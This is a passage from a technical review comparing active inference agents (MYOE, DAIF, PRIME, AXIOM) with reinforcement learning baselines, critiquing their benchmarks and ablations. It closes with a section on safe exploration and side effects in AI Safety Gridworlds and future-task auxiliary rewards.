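Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless found that MYOE succeeded more often than the reinforcement learning agents they compared it with. They tested it on 32 simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button and moving a kettle, with a million training steps and four trials for each. They gave DreamerV3 the same demonstrations and trained it partly by behaviour cloning, in which an agent learns to copy recorded actions. Averaged over the tasks, MYOE succeeded 88% of the time, DreamerV3 52%, and two agents based on PPO 7% and 10%. MYOE and DreamerV3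 were within two percentage points of each other on 12 tasks. DreamerV3 never succeeded on 11 others, where MYOE's success rates ranged from 8% to 100%.

The gaps were smaller on real robots, which had only 125 episodes to learn in. MYOE picked up a block in 89% of its last 20 episodes, compared with 81% for DreamerV3. In a reaching task, MYOE succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 29% for PPO with behaviour cloning and 17% for DreamerV3. The difference between MYOE and PPO could easily be chance, since there were four trials and both had a standard deviation of 11 points.

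Nguyen and colleagues credit preference regret for these gains, but they did not run MYOE without it. MYOE also differs from DreamerV3 in its preference model, the inputs to its actor and its use of its own successes as examples. Any of these could explain the results, and an RL agent could use all of them.

### Active inference without a world model

*Distributional Active Inference* takes the merger further by removing the world model. Its agent, DAIF, uses a form of distributional RL, which estimates the whole range of returns that might follow an action instead of just the average. DAIF does this by learning quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the return the agent has a 90% chance of not exceeding. During training, an estimate of this quantile adds 0.9 to the loss when it is 1 unit too low and 0.1 when it is 1 unit too high, so it settles where it is too low only a tenth of the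 time.

The theory begins with active inference but treats the preference distribution as an intervention that fixes what the agent will observe. Observations then no longer depend on the hidden states, so they can't provide information about those states, and the information gain disappears. The remaining objective has three terms, which are a term for fitting the world model, the expected log preference and an entropy bonus. The paper describes the last two as maximum-entropy policy search, as in soft actor-critic. DAIF then replaces the world model with a network that estimates the quantiles directly.

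What DAIF adds to ordinary distributional RL is an estimate of how uncertain each quantile is. The critic maximises

$$\ln \tau(1-\tau) + \psi(\alpha) - \ln\beta - \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\ell_\tau(G-\mu)$$

Here μ is the estimate of quantile τ, *G* is the bootstrapped target, $\ell_\tau$ is the asymmetric loss described above and ψ is the digamma function, which is related to factorials. The network outputs α and β for each state and action. The ratio α/β is larger when the network's confidence is higher, and it gives errors more weight. The other terms prevent the network from reducing the loss by always outputting low confidence.

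The paper also proves that compressing states into a simpler hidden representation can speed up learning, provided neither compressing the states nor mapping back to the originals stretches the differences between states too much. In Latent RiverSwim, a test that illustrates this, the agent observes two coordinates, but only a weighted combination of them affects what happens. A 50 × 50 grid has 2,500 possible observations but only 50 hidden states. As the grid grew, a Bayesian model-based RL agent and an ordinary distributional one stopped solving the task, while DAIF kept solving it. When there was no simpler structure to find, the agents did about equally well on large grids.

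The larger test covered 19 continuous-control environments, five of which used camera images as input. The most informative baseline is DTD3, a version of DAIF without the active inference component. DSAC is a leading distributional actor-critic method. The table gives each method's average rank by final score, where 1 is best.

| Environments | DAIF | DTD3 | DSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robots (7) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
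| Simulated bodies, state as input (7) | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Simulated bodies, images as input (5) | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

DAIF took about 12% more computing time than DTD3. Ranks do not show how large the differences were, but the comparison with DTD3 is the best evidence among these agents that something derived from active inference improves performance. The continuous-control tests did not include DreamerV3 or any agent that minimises EFE, so they do not show whether leaving out the world model or the information gain reduces performance.

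The paper acknowledges that DAIF has no explicit EFE objective and no separate term for information. In a further ablation, DAIF did better with random noise in its actions than with the entropy bonus, so even less of the original theory was left. The remaining component, a learned uncertainty for each quantile, could also have come from Bayesian statistics, where researchers had linked quantile estimation to the same probability distribution by 2001.

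### Information gain as a count

Furutanpey and Dustdar made the opposite choice and kept information gain but removed preferences. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, describe PRIME, an agent that explores without any reward from its environment. It aims to maximise

$$U(s,a) = I(\theta; S'\mid s,a,D) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(S'\mid s,a,\theta)\right]$$

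where *D* is the agent's experience so far. The first term is the information that the next state, *S*′, will provide about the model's parameters, θ. The second is a penalty for randomness that no amount of learning can remove, which Furutanpey and Dustdar added themselves.

With λ at 0.5, the value used in the experiments, tossing a coin the agent knows is fair scores −0.347. Tossing a coin that has either two heads or two tails scores 0.693 the first time, when the agent does not know which it has, and zero after that. PRIME should therefore explore what it can learn and then prefer predictable surroundings.

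The agent does not calculate either term exactly. Furutanpey and Dustdar intended to estimate information gain partly from the disagreement among five value networks, but the networks converged and their disagreement fell to about 10⁻⁷. In practice, the estimate comes from a count:

$$V_{epi} = \kappa\gamma^2\tanh^2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N+1}}\right)$$

*N* is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that situation. With the settings used, the bonus falls from 0.235 for the first try to 0.004 after 99 tries. RL researchers have used such count bonuses for years, and in 2016 Bellemare and colleagues related them mathematically to information gain. So the working part of the estimator is an established RL exploration bonus with a new derivation.

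Information gain depends on what the agent already knows, and PRIME offers a practical solution to this problem. It freezes its reward for a period, trains as if the reward depended only on the state and action, and then updates the reward. The standard guarantees for learning values apply within each period.

Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME on two 10 × 10 grids, with 15 seeds for each method. In Butterflies, six butterflies move at random and the agent can catch them. In Maze, the agent has to find the exit and nothing else moves. The intrinsically motivated agents trained without reward for catching butterflies or finding the exit. Among the baselines, SMiRL seeks familiar states, Disagreement seeks states on which the models in an ensemble disagree, and RND seeks states for which it cannot yet predict the output of a fixed random network.

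| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 100% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Deep Q-network trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

SMiRL and Disagreement each failed on one task, as Furutanpey and Dustdar predicted, but RND did well on both. PRIME caught slightly more butterflies than RND but was clearly worse in the maze. The maze scores are each agent's best average over 20 consecutive episodes. By the end of training, PRIME reached the exit only 4% of the time, because it had nothing left to learn there. The theory predicts this for an agent without preferences, but to use PRIME for solving the maze, someone would have to save the agent at its peak or give it a task reward.

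The design of the count helped PRIME catch butterflies. The count records the agent's position and the number of butterflies left, but not where they are. Each catch therefore makes every position register as new again, which gives the agent a reason to catch another. Furutanpey and Dustdar also chose PRIME's settings with these two tasks in mind, while the baselines kept their published settings.

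The ablations had small effects. With one value network instead of five, PRIME caught 3.29 butterflies and reached the exit in 70% of episodes at its best. Without the mechanism that suspends the noise penalty near unexplored states, the figures were 3.34 and 73%. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the effect of the single network on butterflies remained statistically significant, and only on one of two tests. Neither ablation removed the noise penalty itself, and the tasks have no lasting source of noise like the television, so the penalty's benefit is untested.

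### How each side reads the convergence

Critics can take these agents as confirmation that active inference adds little to RL beyond an exploration bonus. Even *Distributional Active Inference*, which uses the framework, states that earlier work mostly rederived known exploration methods and that active inference "has not delivered major practical gains in state-of-the-art RL".

However, the claim that "only a bonus is new" applies only to PRIME. The contrastive agent and DAIF have no information bonus, and MYOE has only a small entropy term. These three agents are distinctive in how they represent goals or uncertainty. This is also awkward for supporters of active inference, because information gain is the part of EFE they most often present as an advantage over RL.

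Supporters can answer that sharing methods with RL is still progress, because a framework is useful if it leads designers to methods that work, whatever those methods are later called. The contrastive agent came from taking preferences over observations seriously, and DAIF's uncertainty estimates helped it outperform an otherwise similar RL agent. Mazzaglia and colleagues openly borrowed from Dreamer, partly to show that methods for scaling up RL also work for active inference.

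Both readings fit the results, because benchmark scores cannot show where an idea came from or whether RL researchers would have found it anyway. The results do support the narrower conclusion that Dreamer would be essentially the contrastive active inference agent if it received the contrastive score as its reward and the same action entropy bonus. The practical choice is then how to specify the agent's task, for example with a reward, a picture or a few demonstrations, and RL agents can use all three.

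## AXIOM and the Gameworld 10k benchmark

AXIOM (Active eXpanding Inference with Object-centric Models) is an active inference agent that learns simple arcade games from images. The company VERSES, where Karl Friston was chief scientist, released it in May 2025. VERSES's *Mastering Gameworld 10k in Minutes with the AXIOM ‘Digital Brain’* promoted it to non-specialists as a new class of AI agent. Unlike the agents that started from Dreamer, AXIOM has no neural networks and does not train on stored experience. Over ten games of 10,000 steps each, its total score was far higher than those of BBF and DreamerV3. According to the ablations, much of this lead came from its world model and none from information gain, which lowered the average score in most games.

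### Four mixture models

A mixture model describes data as a set of clusters, or components, each with its own typical values and spread. AXIOM uses four mixture models in sequence. In Explode, one of the Gameworld 10k games, the player slides a bucket along the bottom of the screen to catch falling bombs.

The slot mixture model divides the image into objects by assigning each of a frame's 33,600 pixels to one of at most 32 slots, according to the pixel's colour and position. A slot is a patch of similar colour in one part of the screen, such as the bucket. AXIOM describes each slot with ten numbers for its position, velocity, colour, width and height, and how long it has been out of sight.

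The identity mixture model sorts the slots into types by colour and shape. AXIOM then learns how bombs behave in general, so it can predict the path of a new bomb as soon as it appears.

The transition mixture model is a library of up to 500 simple movements, which all objects share. Each movement is a linear rule:

$$x_{t+1} \approx D_l\,x_t + b_l$$

Here *x* is the object's list of numbers, and $D_l$ and $b_l$ define movement *l*, which might be falling or moving right. AXIOM represents a complicated path as a series of these movements.

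The recurrent mixture model predicts which movement comes next. It has up to 5,000 components, each representing a kind of situation. A component covers an object's type, position and velocity, the type and distance of the nearest object, the player's action, and the movement and reward that followed. When a bomb reaches the bucket, the matching component predicts that the bomb will disappear and that the reward will be 1. AXIOM can predict many steps ahead by repeatedly choosing a movement and applying it.

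AXIOM's developers built in the assumptions that the screen contains coloured objects, that these objects move in simple ways, and that an object is affected mainly by its nearest neighbour, so the agent does not have to learn them. They name the need for built-in assumptions as the main limitation of their work and hope that later agents will discover such assumptions from data.

### Adding and merging components

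All four models start small and grow. When a new observation arrives, AXIOM calculates how well each existing component explains it. If even the best fit falls below a threshold, AXIOM creates a new component centred on the observation. In the recurrent model, the threshold is a log density of −10. A single event can therefore add a new rule, whereas a neural network usually needs many small adjustments.

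The rules learned this way are too specific. Suppose the player loses a point when a ball leaves the bottom of the screen a fifth of the way across, and another when a ball leaves four-fifths of the way across. AXIOM may store the two events as separate components and have no good prediction for a ball that leaves in the middle.

To generalise, AXIOM tries merging up to 2,000 pairs of similar components of the recurrent model every 500 steps, a procedure called Bayesian model reduction. In the example, merging would give one component centred halfway across the screen, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 screen widths, so it would also cover the middle. AXIOM keeps a merge only if the simpler model predicts rewards and movements at least as well on data sampled from the model itself.

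The AXIOM paper describes this test in one place as lowering EFE, but the algorithm compares evidence lower bounds, which do not involve preferences. An RL agent with the same world model could merge its components in the same way.

### Planning for reward and information

Before each move, AXIOM simulates 512 plans of 32 steps, three times each. It uses a variant of the cross-entropy method in which about half of the plans are random and most of the rest resemble the best plans from the previous move. With the published settings, a plan's score is

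$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{31} 0.99^{\tau}\left(\hat{r}_\tau + 0.1\,IG_\tau\right)$$

where $\hat{r}_\tau$ is the predicted reward and $IG_\tau$ is the information gain about the parameters of the recurrent model. At this weight, a nat of information is worth a tenth of a point. If a collision costs 1 point, a plan that includes one must promise about 10 extra nats to be worthwhile.

The printed equations for EFE have a sign error. They subtract the information gain from the utility and then negate the result, so an agent that minimised the printed quantity would avoid information, as did most of the agents that Champion and colleagues tested. AXIOM's behaviour shows that the program did not have this error. The agent sought informative events early in training, and its information gain fell as its model improved.

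This objective is simpler than exact EFE because it does not involve matching a distribution of outcomes. In the dial example, AXIOM would choose outcome A every time once it had learned how the dial worked, because it would have no more information to gain about its parameters. AXIOM is therefore a reward maximiser with a curiosity bonus, as the weak relabelling claim predicts. Many RL researchers would describe it as a model-based RL agent.

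### Ten games in 10,000 steps

In an earlier blog post, VERSES had set itself a different challenge, Atari 10k, in which an agent would have to reach human-level play after 12 minutes. For AXIOM, the company instead built Gameworld 10k, a set of ten Atari-style games, with help from a large language model. VERSES explained that Atari games have accidental quirks that conflict with natural assumptions about objects, and that an agent may need a separate value network to cope with the games' misleading feedback. Gameworld replaces these quirks with regularities that mirror intuitive physics.

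Gameworld is a reasonable test of whether the assumptions built into AXIOM speed up learning, but it also favours an agent that has them. People can learn to play the games within minutes. The developers designed them so that success would not depend on difficult exploration or on working out which of many earlier actions led to a reward. AXIOM has no value network, so it cannot take account of rewards more than 32 steps away.

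Each game has two to five actions. The player earns 1 point for a success and loses 1 for a failure. The developers ran each agent with ten seeds. They used the published settings for BBF and DreamerV3, except that they replaced BBF's frame-skipping with a method that combines two consecutive frames, and they set how much DreamerV3 trained per step. They shrank the images to 84 × 84 pixels for BBF and 96 × 96 for DreamerV3, following the published versions, while AXIOM received the full 210 × 160.

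The table gives the total reward over 10,000 steps, as a mean and standard deviation over the seeds.

| Game | The player's task | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | Fly a bird between pipes | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 |
| Bounce | Beat an opponent at a version of Pong | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 |
| Cross | Cross a road with eight lanes | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 |
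| Drive | Avoid other cars | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 |
| Explode | Catch bombs in a bucket | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 |
| Fruits | Catch fruit and avoid rocks | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 |
| Gold | Collect coins and avoid dogs | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 |
| Hunt | Collect good items and avoid bad ones | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 |
| Impact | Break bricks with a ball | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 |
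| Jump | Jump over obstacles | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 |

The developers write that AXIOM's average matched or exceeded those of both baselines in every game, but the table shows that AXIOM had the lowest mean of the three agents in Cross and Drive. The differences are too large to dismiss as noise, since AXIOM trailed DreamerV3 by about 3.5 standard errors in Cross and BBF by about five in Drive.

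The mean scores sum to 712 points for AXIOM, 15 for BBF and 21 for DreamerV3. These totals are crude because some games offer far more points than others. Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt account for 678 points of AXIOM's 691-point lead over DreamerV3. AXIOM's lead was large and consistent in these four games, while in the others it led by less, tied or lost.

AXIOM also still had room to improve in some games. Aviate, Drive and Jump give only penalties, so the best possible score is zero. AXIOM's average score was equivalent to one crash every 111 steps in Aviate and every 204 steps in Drive.

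### Where the advantage comes from

The developers ran AXIOM without information gain and without merging. They also tried a version in which they set by hand how close two objects must be to affect each other, instead of having AXIOM learn it. The table gives the mean total reward.

| Game | Full AXIOM | No information gain | No merging | Distance set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −87 | −76 |
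| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 8 | 34 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −34 | −18 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −67 | −22 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 165 | 234 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 141 | 209 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | 45 | 189 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 48 | 231 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 197 | 192 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −45 | −38 |
| Sum | 712 | 849 | 371 | 935 |

AXIOM's mean score was higher without information gain in eight of the ten games. Several of these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, but those in Cross and Drive are clear. The main exception is Bounce, where information gain helped the agent earn reward sooner.

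The developers' explanation is that collisions are among the most informative events early in a game, so an agent that values information will run into things several times to learn what happens. In these games, it usually loses a point each time. They found that in Explode, information gain affected behaviour only for the first few hundred steps, after which expected reward determined the agent's choices.

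Total reward can also make an agent that explores too little look successful. In Cross, the agent without information gain hit a few cars and then stopped trying to cross the road. It still scored −7, the best of any agent in the table. The full agent kept trying and lost many more points.

Once AXIOM had merged its experiences of moving up without a collision, it treated every safe step up the road as the same familiar event, which made the cars more informative by comparison. Without merging, each position on the road had its own component, so the top of the screen counted as unfamiliar and the agent had a reason to go there. This version lost 34 points in total, but it was the best of the three at Cross over the final 1,000 steps. As with PRIME's counts in the butterfly game, how informative a situation is to the agent depends on how the agent groups situations.

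Across the whole benchmark, merging mattered far more than information gain. Removing merging lowered AXIOM's score by 341 points, 303 of them in Gold and Hunt. In those games the player moves freely in two dimensions, so a rule learned in one place is useful in many others.

Even without merging, AXIOM scored 350 points more than DreamerV3. Its object slots, movement library, ability to learn from single events and planner could all contribute, but the developers did not remove any of these, so their separate effects are unknown. The version with a hand-set distance scored highest of all, though the developers had to adjust the distance to suit the game. This result suggests that AXIOM does well largely because it starts with useful knowledge, and that more knowledge improves it further.

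### Size, speed and longer training

AXIOM had 0.3 million to 1.6 million parameters, depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for the baseline BBF and 420 million for the baseline DreamerV3. Updating its model took 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3.

Planning takes much longer than updating, however. It took AXIOM 252 milliseconds per step with 64 plans and 534 with 512. BBF does not plan, so AXIOM with 512 plans needed about four times as long per step. The developers give a training time of about 30 minutes for both agents, but AXIOM's step times imply between 45 and 92 minutes for 10,000 steps. They also report that fewer plans made no significant difference to the score, so AXIOM could probably run faster without scoring much lower.

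The developers then trained the baselines for 100,000 steps on Gold and Hunt, the two games with the largest gaps. In Hunt, BBF eventually matched the score that AXIOM had reached after 10,000 steps, while DreamerV3 made no measurable progress. In Gold, both baselines improved but levelled off below AXIOM. These runs show that the gap was more than a brief early lead, but they cover only two games, and the baselines' settings came from work on other tasks. The developers' summary that the baselines' performance "does eventually improve" is wrong for DreamerV3 on Hunt.

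### Changing colours and shapes

Halfway through training, the developers changed either the shape of every object or all the colours on the screen. They describe these as changes to the game's mechanics, but the rules stayed the same, so the tests measure whether an agent copes with a new appearance.

AXIOM coped well with new shapes because its identity model still matched the objects to the right types. New colours often reduced its score because it treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved, although it recovered quickly. DreamerV3 also coped with new shapes and sometimes did temporarily worse after a colour change. BBF seemed unaffected by either change. The developers suggest that BBF had learned too little by step 5,000 for the change to disrupt it, which is plausible but untested.

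AXIOM's slots store colour and shape as separate, readable numbers, so the developers could make the identity model ignore colour when they changed the objects' colours. In Explode, this removed the effect of the change. It did not help in Hunt or Fruits, where good and bad objects have the same shape and differ only in colour. This readability was an advantage over the baselines, but using it required a person to know in advance which feature would become unreliable.

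### What an object-centric baseline would show

Unlike AXIOM, BBF and DreamerV3 do not divide the screen into objects. They also differ from AXIOM in learning method, planning and objective, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. An RL agent that also works with objects would be a better baseline.

Without information gain, AXIOM is in effect a reward maximiser that learns a model of objects and chooses plans by their expected discounted reward. This version had a higher mean score than both baselines in all ten games except Bounce. A reward maximiser can therefore match AXIOM's performance on this benchmark if it has AXIOM's world model.

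How an object-centric agent from RL research would perform on the benchmark remains unknown. Several existed, including OC-STORM and FOCUS, which AXIOM's developers discuss as related work but did not test. *Dyn-O* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) offers another possible starting point. Its system divides images into slots, as AXIOM does, but uses neural networks to represent the objects and predict what they will do next. On Procgen, a collection of more detailed video games, it predicted future frames more accurately than DreamerV3.

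This supports the idea that representing objects helps with prediction, whether or not an agent uses active inference. It does not show that Dyn-O would win at Gameworld. Wang and colleagues set out to test how well the system represents objects, how well it predicts, and whether it separates an object's fixed properties from its changing ones, not how many points an agent would score by using it.

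Dyn-O also learned from 100 times as much data as Gameworld allows. For each of seven games, Wang and colleagues collected a million steps of play from an agent they had already trained. Dyn-O also relied on an image encoder trained beforehand on other data, and on masks from SAM 2, a model that outlines the objects in an image. A comparable method that didn't use the masks often split one fish into several slots. Its accuracy at assigning pixels to objects was 0.54 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for Dyn-O.

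That difficulty also matters for AXIOM. Its slots pick out patches of a single colour, which suits Gameworld's plain squares and circles. A character with several colours might be split into several objects, and the rest of the model would then have to learn how the pieces move together.

An object-centric neural agent could do poorly on Gameworld because 10,000 steps are too few to learn to identify objects. A more informative test would give DreamerV3 the list of objects from AXIOM's slots instead of the image. If DreamerV3 then matched AXIOM, AXIOM's advantage would come mostly from how it extracts objects from the image. If a large gap remained, it would likely come from AXIOM's assumptions about movement, its learning from single events and its planner. Neither result would support EFE, because AXIOM did better on average without EFE's information term.

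### The Soothsayer validation

VERSES's *Active Inference Research* page lists a third-party validation of AXIOM by Soothsayer Analytics. *Verses’ AXIOM* (Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal, 2025) is a seven-page document that describes itself as independent. Deshpande and Chauhan worked for Soothsayer, but Agrawal was a research assistant at VERSES. The document does not name who commissioned or paid for the work.

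Deshpande and colleagues reran AXIOM and DreamerV3 on all ten games with ten seeds each. They did not report results for BBF, the ablations or the changes of colour and shape. Their scores for AXIOM were almost identical to the original ones, with a total of 708 compared with 712. DreamerV3's total rose from 21 to 100, mainly because of higher scores in Explode and Impact, but AXIOM's overall lead was still very large.

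In the rerun, DreamerV3 again beat AXIOM in Cross and Drive, and it also scored higher in Impact, by 204 points to 188. In Drive, DreamerV3 lost 39 points and AXIOM lost 49, a difference of more than five standard errors. The difference in Impact was about 9%, but scores varied so much between seeds that it could easily be chance. Deshpande and colleagues write that the gains in Drive and Impact were within 1%, which their table does not support.

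A second measure was the number of steps each agent needed to reach a target score. AXIOM reached its final level of performance in fewer than 2,950 steps in seven of the ten games. In Gold, DreamerV3 reached the target in only three of the ten runs, after an average of 27 steps. No agent learns the game that quickly, so those runs probably passed the target by picking up a coin. This makes total reward a more reliable comparison.

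The timings are useful because they cover whole steps. AXIOM took between 305 and 857 milliseconds per step, and in eight of the ten games it took less than half as long as DreamerV3. At its average of about 475 milliseconds, 10,000 steps would take about 79 minutes, well above the 30 minutes its developers gave.

This replication is good evidence that AXIOM's published scores are reproducible, but much weaker evidence about active inference, because Deshpande and colleagues repeated the original comparison without adding a better baseline or testing the agent's parts separately. They recommend trying AXIOM's principles in more complex settings.

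### Other claims and the end of AI research at VERSES

VERSES's research page carries a press headline saying that AXIOM beat DreamerV3 at the "'Gameworld 10k' Atari Challenge", although Gameworld contains no Atari games. AXIOM's developers name Atari as a more complex domain for future work.

The same page claims that the company's robots, without pre-training, outperformed others at moving objects around a home in Habitat, Meta's simulator for household robots. Doing without pre-training is useful, but a hand-built model can also make it unnecessary, as it did for the Frozen Lake agent.

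According to a headline in VERSES's *Featured Content*, the company's commercial product, Genius, outperformed DeepSeek R1 at the code-breaking game Mastermind. This has little bearing on the relabelling claim, because DeepSeek R1 is a language model and not an RL agent that plans with the game's rules. Mastermind also suits exact reasoning, since the standard version has only 1,296 possible codes. In the 1970s Donald Knuth published a method that always solves it in at most five guesses, and such a method would be a more demanding baseline.

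On 18 June 2026, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it would stop all AI research and development. Its board cited limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of its products and the time they would take to earn revenue. The chief executive, David Scott, said the company already faced "extreme liquidity constraints" when he took over in February. Four months of attempts to raise money, merge or sell assets had failed.

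Friston resigned as chief science officer of VERSES AI, which gave no reason. The company's president and its chief technology officer also resigned, over disagreements with the board, including over unpaid wages. These resignations are reasons to doubt the company's finances and management, but they are not evidence that AXIOM failed as research.

The closure makes it less likely that the original team will run the missing comparisons, but outsiders still can. The GitHub user patham9 has posted a copy of the code, with instructions for training the agent on Gameworld, in a repository titled *AXIOM*. Testing AXIOM against an object-centric RL agent, or on games that its developers did not design, would be far more informative than repeating the published runs, which would add little to the Soothsayer results.

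## Harmful exploration and side effects

Safe exploration means avoiding harm while learning, as when a robot that isn't waterproof has to find its way around a pond. Avoiding side effects means not disturbing things unrelated to the task, such as a vase on the shortest path. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes safe exploration as a learning problem and side effects as a reward design problem, and warns that methods for either one only partly solve the other. Some supporters of active inference say that minimising expected free energy (EFE) makes agents cautious, which would help with both. There seem to be no experiments on this, and the formulas suggest that an active inference agent protects only what its preferences cover.

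### The claim that risk makes agents cautious

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) argue in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* that the risk term of EFE promotes cautious behaviour. If a plan probably leads to a state with a very low preference, the divergence between predicted and preferred states is large, so the agent avoids the plan. Their discussion of alignment, which they describe as conceptual, includes no experiments.

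They also write that in an unfamiliar environment the agent first acts mainly to reduce ambiguity, and minimises risk effectively only once it has enough information. Their example is an AI assistant that asks clarifying questions, which harms nobody. This order is a concern for a robot, because it would explore most while it still knew little about what was dangerous.

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make this argument most fully in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*. In their T-maze, the agent has two moves, and it gains $1,000 for each step in one arm and loses $1,000 for each step in the other. It can visit the cue and then collect a certain $1,000, or it can gamble on an arm and end with either $2,000 or nothing. Both plans earn $1,000 on average. In their account, the EFE agent visits the cue because it is risk-averse, while an agent that maximises reward plus information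 gain has no reason to prefer the cue to an arm.

This doesn't follow from the formulas if the log preference equals the payoff, as it apparently does in the example (the printed preferences have the wrong sign). Gambling on an arm first then has an average log preference of zero, the same as visiting the cue first. Either move reveals the layout, so they also tie on information gain, ambiguity and the entropy of the predicted states. The second move earns $1,000 in both cases. The EFE agent is therefore indifferent between the two first moves, as it was between Kuhn's two mountains.

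The designer has to make a loss count for more than an equal gain for the agent to prefer the cue. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues concede that an RL agent would also visit the cue if its designer scored the loss as −1,001 and penalised staying put by 1. They object that tuning rewards by hand is difficult, and that nothing determines whether the loss should be −1,001 or −1,005. But the designer of an active inference agent has to make the same choice when specifying its preference distribution.

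The risk term is a divergence that control engineers also minimise, in a method called KL control, as *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) points out. According to *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020), minimising this divergence maximises log preference plus the entropy of the agent's inputs. The entropy part favours unpredictable outcomes, which is odd for a term meant to encourage caution.

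### Planning around danger

Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) claim in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* that a model-free RL agent has to visit a dangerous state before it can learn to avoid it, whereas an agent with a world model can estimate the danger in advance and plan around it. They say this of model-based RL as well as active inference, so it is an argument for having a model, not for minimising expected free energy.

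The agent's model also has to represent the danger. If nobody has built in the fact that water destroys the robot, the robot must infer it from something similar or learn it by entering the water. This applies equally to active inference and reinforcement learning agents.

Murray-Smith and colleagues report no experiments, but two of their imagined systems illustrate the difficulties. A soft companion robot flexes its body to learn about its surroundings and its user, but they note that extreme flexes would probably distress the user even if they were highly informative. A semi-autonomous car, they say, would need hard-coded fallback behaviours "wholly outside of the inference process" to keep it out of danger.

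### Water and boxes in AI Safety Gridworlds

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested putting agents in a toy environment with a simple goal and many obstacles, such as vases, to see whether they could learn to avoid the obstacles without being explicitly told to. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built small environments covering eight safety problems. In the two environments most relevant here, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step.

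Leike and colleagues tested two RL agents, A2C and Rainbow (an extended deep Q-network). Each agent trained for a million steps in each environment, with 20 seeds. They discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the published averages somewhat overstate the agents' performance.

Island navigation tests safe exploration. The robot has to cross an island without entering the water, which would break it and end the episode. At every step it receives its distance from the nearest water, and it is supposed to keep that distance above zero even while learning. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times. Neither had a mechanism for handling constraints, so they ignored the distance.

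The side-effects environment has a box in the agent's way. Pushing the box down into a corner gives the shortest route, but the agent can never get it out again. Pushing it to the right takes longer and leaves the agent able to push it back. A performance score, which the agent never sees, subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of these environments, gives the totals:

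| Route | Reward the agent sees | Hidden performance score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Push the box to the right | 43 | 43 |

Both RL agents pursued the visible reward and ignored whether the box could be moved back. Leike and colleagues expected this, because nothing in the reward suggests that the box matters. They accept that the test can seem unfair, but argue that real reward functions will also omit things people care about.

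Later benchmarks are larger. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) grades agents on both reward and side effects, and describes its trained RL agents as "performant but not safe". Safety Gymnasium, which *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses to test RL with hard constraints, records a separate cost when an agent touches a hazard, moves one or leaves a safe region.

A search of preprints found no tests of active inference agents in AI Safety Gridworlds or in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. The search covered only preprints, so such tests may exist in other publications.

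If someone runs this comparison, the choice of baseline will matter as much as it did in Frozen Lake. An active inference agent whose model already says that water is harmful would easily beat A2C on the island, but so would a model-based RL agent with the same model and a penalty for entering the water. The experimenters should also record how often each agent reaches the goal, because an agent that has stopped exploring, like the one that settled on a single action in the dSprites task, might have few accidents but never reach it.

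### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

Krakovna and colleagues propose a remedy for side effects that doesn't require anyone to list the objects an agent should spare. They reason that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If it has broken the vase, it can't put flowers in it. They therefore give an RL agent an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks:

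$$r_{aux}(s) = w\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

*F*(*i*) is the probability of future task *i*, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state *s*, and *w* is the weight on future tasks. *D*(*s*) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, a future task that would take ten steps contributes 0.904 times its probability, and a task the agent has made impossible contributes nothing. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state of the environment as an equally likely goal.

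This reward also has a side effect. In an environment called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it. Eating the dish rules out every future task that involves it, so the reward gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. They prevent it by comparing the agent's situation with what would have happened if it had done nothing since the start of the episode, so the agent gets no credit for preserving a task that would have become impossible anyway.

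Starting the comparison at the beginning of the episode also accounts for delayed damage. Suppose the agent opens a door on its way out, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the comparison started after the agent opened the door, the broken vase would count as something that would have happened anyway. Starting earlier gives the agent a reason to close the door.

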